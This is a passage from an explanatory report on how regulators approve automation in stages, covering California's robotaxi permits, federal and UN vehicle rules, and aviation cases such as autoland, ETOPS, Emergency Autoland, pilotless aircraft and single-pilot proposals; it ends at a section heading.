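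| Lands an airliner, with a remote person ready to respond to alerts | 3A | Catastrophic | 3, or 4 if it can reach safety without that person |
| Lands an airliner with nobody supervising | 3B | Catastrophic | 4 |

Under EASA's initial limits, only the first two uses would have a realistic chance of approval. The FAA would not assign an autonomy level to any of them, but it would probably also prefer to start with the clear-weather display, because the pilot can see the runway and ignore a wrong reading.

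A more autonomous system is not necessarily more dangerous. If a pilot relied on the same display in thick fog, with no other guidance, a small error could cause the aircraft to hit the ground. The system would still be Level 1A, but its software might need assurance level A, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning. On a small drone landing itself at a remote farm, the network could be Level 3B and put almost nobody at risk. The European drone rules would probably place that flight in the specific category. Carrying a passenger would move it to the certified category, even with the same software.

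## How driverless cars win approval for each stage

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which vehicles can drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides which companies can carry passengers in them. On 28 April 2026 the DMV replaced rules dating from 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, explains that the old rules did not require companies to progress from one permit to the next. The new rules require a company to test with a driver and then without one before it can apply to run a driverless service.

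California's permits apply only to vehicles at Level 3 or above. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department judge for itself whether a feature belongs at Level 3 or higher, using demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. This makes it harder for a maker to avoid the rules by declaring a feature Level 2.

### California's three permits

Before its cars reach a public road, a company must test them in controlled conditions that match those they are designed to operate in as closely as practicable. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can then apply for the first permit, which requires a safety driver in the driver's seat. The driver must have held a valid licence for three years, with a nearly clean record over that period, and have no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. Members of the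 public can ride in the cars, but the company cannot take money for the trip.

The second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. Before applying, the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, spread throughout the ODD. The maker of a heavy goods vehicle, which these rules define as one rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, must complete 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 can come from other states if the company supplies the same reports. The company must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 and that staff can monitor the vehicle and talk to its passengers remotely. It must also tell local authorities where, when and with how many vehicles it will test, although these rules don't let them veto the tests.

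The third permit is for deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles for a driverless car and another 500,000 for a driverless lorry, this time under the driverless testing permit. A Level 3 car still needs a person in the driver's seat once on sale, so its maker can count miles from the first permit and skip driverless testing. The company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their ODD, and each vehicle must have a recorder that keeps the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash.

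| Step | Light vehicle | Heavy goods vehicle | Fares from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Controlled tests first | Controlled tests first | No |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver | No |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 further miles without a driver | 500,000 further miles without a driver | Yes, with a CPUC permit (light vehicles) |
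| Widening a deployment permit | 25,000 further test miles | 250,000 further test miles | As before |

Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each step. Driverless heavy lorries must keep to specified routes, and can use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

Few companies have reached the last step. In June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment, including Cruise, which later lost both permits. These permits predate the new mileage rules, so the numbers are weak evidence of how hard those rules are to meet. Some companies ran out of money or moved elsewhere.

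### What the DMV looks at

The mileage requirement sets no maximum number of crashes or system failures, though a company must report both. The DMV decides whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk". A light vehicle's requirement is 50,000 miles, which is far too few to measure how often a car causes serious injuries. Waymo could meet it in a day, since it averaged about 60,000 miles a day between 2023 and September 2025, by the Assembly's figures. The requirement is more useful for checking that a newcomer has driven in the places it wants to serve and has not skipped a stage.

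The DMV's judgement therefore depends heavily on the safety case, which companies must describe even for the first permit. The description has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm without any fault, as when low sun blinds a working camera
- the safety of the AI
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which includes the people and procedures around the vehicle

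For driverless testing and deployment, the description must also explain how remote staff work, including the average and longest delays on their link to the car.

The DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence, and this description can be much shorter than the case itself. The department can ask for more information and consult outside experts, which could help a good reviewer find a weak argument. But a reviewer who doesn't know what to ask for may see only the company's summary of its own reasoning.

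After approval, the company has to keep reporting. During testing, it files monthly reports of system failures and of driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane. After deployment, it files quarterly reports that include the miles driven. At both stages, it sends crash reports to the DMV in the federal format, and California will keep requiring them even if the federal government stops. The DMV has dropped "disengagement" reports, which counted how often the automation switched off or a test driver took over for safety. Those counts were hard to compare because a cautious driver produces more disengagements than a relaxed one with the same software.

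The new reports focus on how the car behaves in traffic. During testing, a company must report each time a car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. A car that brakes sharply for no reason can cause a rear-end collision for which the driver behind gets the blame. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

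Until now, the DMV learned about stuck cars from the news and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the company kept one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Companies applying for driverless permits must now certify that staff will answer such calls within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official request.

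Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's briefing, the notice carries no fixed penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine.

### Changes that need a new approval

A deployment permit does not expire, but a company must apply to amend it before making certain changes, such as adding a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changing its operating hours or SAE level, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The company must also update its safety case and drive the further test miles shown in the table. These changes correspond closely to the stages of a real rollout. For example, a company that adds freeways after city streets must apply to the DMV for an amendment even though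 its cars remain at Level 4.

One important change missing from the list is fleet size. A company may have to describe its expected fleet in the safety case, and the DMV can reduce the size of a fleet that causes problems, but growth from 100 cars to 1,000 does not by itself require an amendment. The DMV can also restrict where a fleet drives, as it did when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

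The company also does not need approval for each new version of its software. It certifies that it will update the system to improve safety and keep up with traffic law. Requiring approval every time could delay safety fixes, but without it, the software on the road can differ a good deal from the software the original safety case covered, and only the company has checked the difference.

### Waymo's internal gate

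Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve its software. Before releasing each new version, it reviews whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The criteria cover engineering, such as cybersecurity and the handling of faults, and behaviour on the road, including obedience to traffic law, predicted collisions and how often the car gets stuck. The reviewers also consider problems that have come up in service.

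Waymo's paper on collision avoidance testing describes one of these checks. The company uses human crash records and its own driving data to assemble scenarios in which another road user creates a sudden danger. It runs the software through them, mostly in simulation, and compares the results with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The software has to do at least as well as this model across groups of similar scenarios. This standard is demanding because many real crashes involve a driver who is drunk, tired or looking elsewhere.

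The total for a whole group of scenarios can hide a new version's decline in one rare situation if it improves in most of the others, so reviewers need other evidence as well. Senior staff then weigh everything and decide. Outsiders can study the method but cannot see most of the results behind a particular release.

### A separate permit to carry passengers

To sell rides, a company needs both the DMV's approval and a permit from the CPUC, which regulates hired passenger transport. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

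The CPUC has its own stages. In 2018 it created two pilot programmes for passenger service, one with a driver in the car and one without. In 2020 it added two deployment programmes, again with and without a driver, under which companies can collect fares. CPUC staff draft a resolution on each application for driverless deployment, and the commissioners vote on it. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service across the city, citing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic. The commissioners approved the service that August, and a legal challenge to their decision failed.

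Needing approval from two agencies can add months to an expansion. The DMV approved Waymo's plans for the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California in 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026 and added to its filing in May, and the approval took effect on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the company would concentrate on San Diego first rather than launch across the whole permitted area at once.

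### What federal law controls

US federal law has no equivalent of these steps because manufacturers certify their own cars. Most robotaxis have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the federal safety standards as ordinary cars do. Companies that remove these controls have trouble meeting the standards, which were written for cars with human drivers. The braking standard, for example, requires brakes that the driver operates by foot.

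A company that wants to leave out required equipment can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It generally has to show that the vehicle would be about as safe without the equipment. The exemption normally lasts two years, and the company can sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any twelve months. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised this cap in steps to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass it. Nuro received an exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people and so has little need for mirrors. General Motors applied in 2022 for a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and had received no decision when it withdrew the request in 2024.

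A maker can instead declare that its unusual vehicle already complies, though with designs this new, that depends heavily on how the maker interprets the standard. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did this in 2022 with a vehicle that has no driver's controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency closed it in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads. Tesla has also certified its Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, and that certification has been queried.

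NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. In 2022 it changed its crash-protection rules so they could apply to vehicles with no driver's seat. It has since proposed to change the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive. Once such a change becomes final, a maker no longer needs an exemption from that requirement, with the cap on vehicle numbers that an exemption carries. The change would not require anyone to show that the software drives well.

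To test or deploy a vehicle without manual controls in California, a company must show the DMV that the vehicle meets every federal standard or has a federal exemption. Zoox, whose vehicles lack manual controls, therefore needs federal, DMV and CPUC approval to charge for rides in the state, while Waymo's cars with ordinary controls need only the two state permits.

### The United Nations rules

The UN rules began with one narrow task, keeping a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, allowed Level 3 systems to do this at up to 60 kilometres per hour, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Governments later raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes. Manufacturers were slower to raise speeds. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot at 60 kilometres per hour in 2021 and at 95 in 2024.

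Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention and to warn a driver who is not.

On 24 June 2026 governments adopted two much broader rules, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, which are not tied to a single manoeuvre or type of road. Their content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. Countries that apply a UN Regulation accept one another's type approvals. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries with self-certification, which write it into their own law. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, shows that Regulation 185 covers buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles as well as cars.

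Under the new rules, an auditor first examines the company's safety management system, which covers how it finds hazards, assigns responsibility and responds to problems, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. The company must then make a safety case for the particular driving system and show that the simulations behind it are credible, for instance by comparing them with real drives. In-service monitoring follows approval.

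The forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so they could apply to vehicles without driver's controls, according to UN News. NHTSA is making similar changes a few standards at a time. China is preparing national rules based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to its delegate in a meeting report reproduced in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

### Britain, Germany and China

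Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company that obtains authorisation is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027 and to allow small passenger pilots before then.

Germany legalised Level 4 driving in defined areas in 2021. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority separately approves the area where it will operate. California's rules do not require a separate approval for local conditions. Under the German law, a human "technical supervisor" must be available to authorise manoeuvres or switch the system off, but does not have to watch each vehicle constantly.

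China began issuing Level 3 permits on a very small scale. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved one car from Changan, for congested traffic at up to 50 kilometres per hour on specified roads in Chongqing, and one from Arcfox, for up to 80 kilometres per hour on specified roads in Beijing. Each permit specifies a vehicle, a maximum speed and a set of roads, so the approval defines the stage. This gives the authorities close control, but a company must apply again to use more roads.

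### When an exception becomes a general rule

Regulators often grant a new kind of vehicle a temporary exemption and later have to decide whether to make it permanent. The CPUC faced that decision in 2026. Its ordinary rules require a 19-point inspection of items such as windscreen wipers, mirrors and the speedometer, none of which Zoox's vehicle has. For pilot services, staff could grant an exemption for twelve months and renew it once, but some pilots have lasted longer. For deployed services, the commissioners had to issue an order for every exemption, even when nobody objected.

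CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, would clarify that a vehicle does not need an exemption for equipment that state and federal law do not require it to have. Other recurring exemptions would last as long as the company remained authorised and the facts behind them still held, and staff could revoke them if those facts changed. The proposal needed a commissioners' vote to take effect, and the earliest possible date was 8 October. It is part of a wider review of passenger-service rules that began in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025).

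The CPUC says it made the change because nobody had contested the exemptions and staff had seen no safety problems connected with them. The lack of safety problems is weak evidence if the fleet is small, but how much evidence a regulator needs should depend on what the exemption removes. A mirror helps a human driver see, so a vehicle that no human can drive loses nothing without one, and a sound argument is enough to justify the exemption. An exemption that lets a car drive faster or carry passengers without a safety driver removes some protection, so the regulator needs a record of how the vehicles have performed.

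Under European law, a country can provisionally approve a technology that existing rules do not allow, but the approval applies only on its own territory until the European Commission authorises a wider one. If the Commission does so, it must start adapting the general rules. This prevents an exception from lasting indefinitely, but it also lets one country's early judgement influence the rules for all the others. In the United States, NHTSA has no such duty and can renew exemptions for years without changing the standard.

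### Fixed tests or safety cases

Regulation 157 shows what a fixed test can do. Its original text required a car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle cutting into its lane if the time to collision, in seconds, was more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 represents firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a short delay before the brakes bite. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of roughly 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Any competent laboratory can run this test, and every maker knows in advance what it has to achieve.

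Fixed tests are fair and hard to argue with, and they suit American law, which requires objective standards. But a product can pass a fixed test and still perform badly elsewhere. In the diesel scandal that came to light in 2015, Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly only while it lasted. A driving system could fail in the same way without any dishonesty if its developers tuned it to the published manoeuvres. Nor can anyone write a test for every odd thing a car might meet in a city, such as a fallen power line.

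A safety case can cover unusual hazards such as the power line, because the company has to explain how it looked for them and what the car does when it meets one. The same rule can then apply to both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. According to UNECE, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that this is why the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

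But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and read it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had treated the work largely as paperwork. The case missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

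Mutual recognition makes it even more important that the authority assessing a safety case is competent. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the draft's expertise requirements applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. If one careless authority accepts a weak safety case, many countries could therefore recognise the approval. A fixed test carries less of this risk, since another country can repeat it.

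The stronger position is to require fixed tests for dangers that everyone can foresee and a safety case for the rest. Regulation 157 already combined its formula with an audit of the maker's safety processes. California also uses both approaches, but its fixed requirement is weaker because it specifies only a number of miles, not how well the car must drive them.

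## How aircraft automation wins approval for each stage

Unlike a robotaxi company logging test miles in California, an airline that wants to land automatically in fog must complete a set number of landings and achieve a required success rate. Airliners have landed this way for more than fifty years, which provides an unusually long record of how a machine can take over a dangerous task in stages.

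### Landing in fog

A pilot approaching in cloud usually follows radio beams down to a *decision height*. A pilot who cannot see enough of the runway's lights or markings to land at that point must climb away in a "go-around". Regulators sort these approaches into categories by decision height and by *runway visual range*, the distance a pilot on the centre line can see along the runway.

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range (European limits) |
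|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | At least 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | At least 300 metres |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Less than 300 metres, down to 75 |

Regulators once divided Category III into A, B and C. Category IIIC had no minimum visibility, but an aircraft that landed in zero visibility would still have to find its way off the runway. The training company Sassofia notes that Europe has never used IIIC.

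EASA requires the pilot to see less before landing when the autopilot is better able to keep working after a failure. Under its *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022), a pilot at the decision height in Category II must see at least three consecutive lights and, in most cases, something that runs across the approach path, such as a bar of lights. In Category III, the requirement depends on what happens when the autopilot fails. A "fail-passive" autopilot disconnects without upsetting the aircraft and leaves the rest to the pilot, who must still see three lights. A "fail-operational" system can finish the landing after a failure, so one centre-line light is enough. EASA lets the pilot land without seeing anything before touchdown only if the system is fail-operational and the approval sets no decision height.

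### One fatal accident in ten million landings

Much of the early work on automatic landing was British, because fog thickened by coal smoke could close Heathrow for days. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group, demonstrated a system in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. By then the unit had good evidence that the system was accurate, but nobody had settled how safe it had to be to carry passengers.

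Britain's Air Registration Board set a limit of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, according to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*. That was roughly a tenth of the fatal accident rate for manual landings at the time. The limit was a forerunner of the maximum failure probabilities now set for aircraft systems in general.

Engineers could not test this directly, because an airline making 10,000 automatic landings a year would need a thousand years to reach ten million. They had to calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts. Suppose that the dangerous part of a landing lasts 30 seconds and that any complete loss of the autopilot in that time is fatal. A single autopilot would have to average about 83,000 hours between failures. If a second, independent autopilot can take over instantly, the landing fails only when both do, and each needs to average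 only about 26 hours. Real calculations were more involved, but this example shows why, as Lumsden writes, duplication brought the reliability required of each autopilot down to "practical levels".

The calculation holds only if the two autopilots fail independently and the changeover succeeds. On the Vickers VC10, a long-range British airliner, the standby autopilot was often slightly out of step with the one that had failed, and the jolt as it took over could make the standby disconnect too. The Hawker Siddeley Trident instead used three channels and shut out any channel whose output differed from that of the other two.

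Airlines introduced the automation one function at a time. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a journal note, records that the Air Registration Board approved "Autoflare" landings in the Trident on 3 June 1965. A week later, 80 passengers flying into Heathrow were the first to experience one on a scheduled flight. The system only raised the nose to soften the touchdown while a pilot kept the aircraft lined up with the runway, although some histories call this a fully automatic landing. Engineers then added control of the throttles. As the radio beams became more accurate, they left the automatic steering engaged ever closer to the ground. The Trident did not win Category III approval until 1972.

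The VC10's developers planned a similar progression, automating pitch control first and steering later. Their trials began with more than 150 automatic touchdowns. Then the third aircraft they tested floated too far along the runway before landing, and they had to reprogram the computer to tolerate differences between individual aircraft. The airline, BOAC, asked its pilots to use the system in good weather to build experience, and planned to submit the record to the government as evidence for lower limits.

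The VC10 reached Category II in 1969 but never Category III, although its system was accurate enough. According to Lumsden, its errors 150 feet above the ground were a matter of inches, but the autopilot kept disconnecting for no good reason. Engineers made many modifications, and it took too long to find out whether each one had worked. BOAC's routes also had less fog than the Trident's, so the equipment was worth less to the airline. Unable to make the system dependable at a reasonable cost, British Airways, BOAC's successor, decided in 1973 to remove it and return to Category I limits.

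### What an airline has to log

Modern approval has two steps. The manufacturer first has to show that the aircraft can land itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* is one source of guidance for this step. Each airline then has to show that it can operate and maintain the system. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO) for Takeoff, Landing* (2018) covers this second step. The two documents replace AC 120-28D, a circular from 1999.

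An airline with no experience of low-visibility landings goes through these steps to reach the lowest American limits:

| Step | Lowest runway visual range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Practice landings | Category I limits | 100 landings, 90 per cent successful |
| First validation phase | 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) | Six months |
| Second validation phase | 700 or 600 feet (about 210 or 180 metres) | Six months |
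| Full approval | 400 or 300 feet (about 120 or 90 metres) | Continued reporting |

The airline can make the practice landings on ordinary passenger flights, and an FAA inspector should watch at least a tenth of them. The crew can see the runway in time to take over, so a failure usually does little harm. The validation phases then test whether the airline's maintenance and procedures keep working over time. An airline that already flies Category II approaches can qualify the same aircraft for Category III with 25 landings, and the FAA can let an operator with a small fleet do up to half of its landings in a simulator.

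The smaller number of landings is a much weaker test. An airline whose automatic landings succeed only 80 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of at least 90 successes in 100 attempts, but about a 10 per cent chance of at least 23 in 25. The reduction is reasonable only because the airline already has a record.

EASA suggests that an airline new to low-visibility approaches make at least 30 approaches for a decision height of 50 feet or more, and at least 100 approaches for a lower one. It expects no more than 5 per cent of low-visibility approaches to be unsuccessful. For an approach to be successful, the aircraft must, among other things, hold its speed to within five knots from 500 feet down. For a successful landing, it must touch down in the right part of the runway without sinking too fast or banking too far. If more than 30 per cent of the approaches are to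 one runway, the airline may need to fly more approaches, because that runway's peculiarities may have affected the results.

A failure rate of one in ten, or even one in twenty, can't be compared directly with a target of one fatal accident in ten million, because most of these failures are harmless, such as a disconnection after which the pilot lands by hand. EASA states that the airline's trial is meant to show that aircraft, crews, maintenance and airports work together for that airline, not to repeat the statistical analysis done for certification. A hundred landings can reveal poor maintenance or a badly trained crew, but almost nothing about a one-in-ten-million event, for which the regulator still depends on the manufacturer's analysis and simulations.

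After approval, European airlines must still keep totals of their low-visibility approaches, and reports of the unsatisfactory ones, for at least five years. Airlines with flight-data monitoring can also grade each deviation as green, yellow or red, and act on a series of yellow ones before anything serious happens.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

Regulators relaxed a limit on extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS) as the measured engine failure rate fell. This makes ETOPS a useful comparison, although it concerns engine reliability, not autonomy.

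From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Jet engines proved far more reliable than piston engines, and the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, which opened North Atlantic routes to twin-engine airliners, and to 180 minutes in 1988. US design rules now tie the permitted time to how often engines of the same type shut down in flight worldwide.

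| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, at most | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine hours |

A lower rate of engine shutdowns can justify a longer diversion. On a ten-hour flight with engines that just meet the 120-minute standard, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the other stops during the two hours it takes to reach an airport is about 1 in 10,000, so the chance of both stopping is about 1 in 10 million. With engines that just meet the 180-minute standard, the chance of both stopping falls to about 1 in 42 million, even though the remaining engine has to last an hour longer.

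As with duplicate autopilots, the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. Contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake made twice, can stop both engines. ETOPS rules therefore restrict airlines from having one mechanic do the same work on both engines during the same visit. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak, a risk that engine shutdown rates had not reflected, and its crew glided to a runway in the Azores.

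ETOPS suits staging well because running an engine for an hour over Kansas is nearly as informative as running it for an hour over the ocean. Airlines could gather most of the evidence for the next stage while still close to an airport. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to accept intensive testing in place of some of this in-service evidence, and the 777 entered service in 1995 already approved for 180 minutes. By then engineers had decades of experience with how jet engines fail. In 2014 the Boeing 787 won approval for 330 minutes and the Airbus A350 for 370.

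### A last resort that worked

Garmin's Emergency Autoland reached the market without a long series of supervised stages in passenger service. If a pilot collapses, a passenger can turn the system on with a button, or it can turn on automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands the plane and stops the engine.

The FAA could compare the landing system with what would probably happen without it, which is a crash, and even an imperfect system is better than that. It is harder to show that the system is safe on flights where nothing is wrong, because it could create a danger by taking control unnecessarily. The pilot can therefore switch it off.

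The first real use of Garmin's system came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system activated automatically and announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but chose to leave the system on as a precaution. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

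The landing showed that the whole sequence could work outside a test, but it was only one landing, and two people on board could have intervened. It also showed that pilots may use a last resort before they strictly need it. That may well be sensible, but regulators will have to watch for it if the system becomes common.

### Aircraft with nobody at the controls

Removing the pilot altogether creates a circular problem, which Vajda and Maris describe in their 2021 report for NASA, *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy*. Certification relies heavily on service history, but a new kind of aircraft has none and cannot build one without flying extensively. Developers have to begin with flights that earn no money and hope to collect enough data quickly.

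Existing flight rules are another difficulty. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, notes in its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) that these rules assume a pilot on board who can see and avoid other aircraft. They do not generally accept a sensor that detects and avoids traffic as a substitute. JARUS sees separate airspace as a temporary option that lets new aircraft gather data away from others, but warns that this cannot continue as traffic grows because airspace is finite.

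Cargo is an obvious place to start, since nobody on board can be hurt. Reliable Robotics, one of the start-ups that told The Air Current they expected a staged path, has automated a Cessna Caravan so that a remote pilot can supervise it from taxi to landing. After the FAA accepted its certification plan, the company flew the aircraft with nobody on board in 2023, but it was still working towards certification at the end of 2025. China's aviation authority moved faster with a different kind of aircraft, certifying the design of AutoFlight's CarryAll in 2024. The CarryAll is a pilotless electric cargo aircraft that weighs about two tonnes and takes off vertically.

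China has also certified a pilotless aircraft for passengers. The EHang EH216-S carries two people on short flights, has no controls for them to use, and is monitored by staff on the ground. Approval came in four parts:

- the design, in October 2023
- the first individual aircraft, in December 2023
- mass production, in April 2024
- two companies that would operate it commercially, in March 2025

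The operators started with sightseeing flights at fixed sites, so the certified aircraft still entered service under tight limits on place and task. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, had expected the American company Wisk to face delay because it was pursuing autonomy without a piloted version first. EHang also skipped the piloted version and was certified in 2023. Its certification shows that a regulator can accept this route for a small aircraft on short, fixed flights, but it is much weaker evidence that one would do so for an air taxi that crosses a busy city among other traffic.

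Software updates could slow all of these projects. Rivera and Dietrich note that any change to an aircraft's software requires recertification, which can take years and cost millions of dollars, whereas some car makers update their software every couple of weeks.

### Drones out of sight

Since 2016, ordinary US rules for small drones have required the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. Companies that wanted to fly farther needed a waiver or exemption, and larger delivery businesses also went through a version of airline certification. Each approval produced some experience, but the FAA had to consider applications one at a time.

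In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Drones would fly below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), depending on the work. A manufacturer would declare that its drone met accepted technical standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. This approach is close to self-certification for cars. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger or riskier operations.

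Unlike California's robotaxi rules, the FAA's proposal would tie the type of approval to fleet size. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, and a larger fleet would require a certificate and a formal safety management system. The proposal would also divide the area beneath flights into five categories by population density and require more protection as density rises. An operator could therefore start over farmland and expand towards a city without the FAA having to write new conditions for each step.

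### One pilot in the cockpit

Regulators have so far refused to let large airliners fly with one pilot. US airline rules require at least two, as Vajda and Maris note, so flying with fewer would require a change in the law or an exemption, even if the automation were perfect.

Manufacturers have mostly asked for a narrower change, called "extended minimum-crew operations". Long flights carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. Under the proposal, these flights would carry two, and one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airbus has pursued the idea for the A350 and Dassault for a business jet, the Falcon 10X.

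Supporters of leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests argue that this is the least busy part of a flight and that automation already does most of the flying. New equipment could monitor the pilot for signs of illness, start a descent if the cabin lost pressure, and wake the resting pilot. Supporters can also point out that airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and that flying became safer as those jobs disappeared.

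EASA commissioned a study of the proposal, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published in 2025. The researchers identified the hazards that would change if one pilot flew alone instead of two together, then assessed whether the available safeguards could restore the same level of safety. They concluded that this could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing at once, would have to leave the controls to use the toilet, and would have nobody there to catch mistakes. A colleague woken in an emergency might be too groggy to help for several minutes.

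Pilots' unions, including the US Air Line Pilots Association and the European Cockpit Association, make many of the same points and add that the motive is to save money. The hazards are real, even though the unions also have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs. In February 2024 the first officer of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control, until the first officer recovered enough to open the door. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable, but if anything else had gone wrong, nobody could have dealt with it.

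After the study, EASA put rules for these operations aside and turned to "smart cockpit" equipment whose value could first be shown with two pilots present.

The history of shrinking crews supports the manufacturers less than it seems to. When equipment took over the navigator's particular job, two pilots remained to notice if it failed. The US presidential task force that endorsed two-person crews for new jets in 1981 could examine years of two-pilot flights on smaller airliners. The second pilot's main contribution, checking the first and taking over if needed, is hard to measure because airlines record accidents and serious incidents but rarely a wrong setting that a colleague noticed and corrected.

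In the accepted cases, either people could observe failures before they became dangerous, or a failure could do only limited harm. Airlines practise automatic landings in clear weather and count engine shutdowns near airports. Emergency Autoland is for a flight already in serious trouble, and the EH216-S puts two passengers at risk. A long-haul flight with a lone pilot could carry more than 300 people. An airline could rehearse this arrangement with the second pilot awake in the next seat and told not to help, but the rehearsal would miss some of the hazards that worried the researchers, such as a pilot being slow to wake or falling ill unnoticed.

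EASA is right to refuse for now, but it need not refuse permanently. Equipment that detects an incapacitated pilot and lands the aircraft would remove one of the strongest objections, and airlines could collect evidence about it while two pilots are still on duty. Even then, regulators would have to revisit older approvals, because EASA still calls for at least two pilots on every Category II or III approach, even when the aircraft lands itself.

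## How much one stage can prove about the next

A company that completes a stage without hurting anyone has some evidence that its system is safe, but the next stage may involve far more miles, unfamiliar roads and no safety driver. How well the clean record supports moving to that stage depends on the record's length, what the company knew beforehand and how much changes between the stages.

### What a clean record rules out

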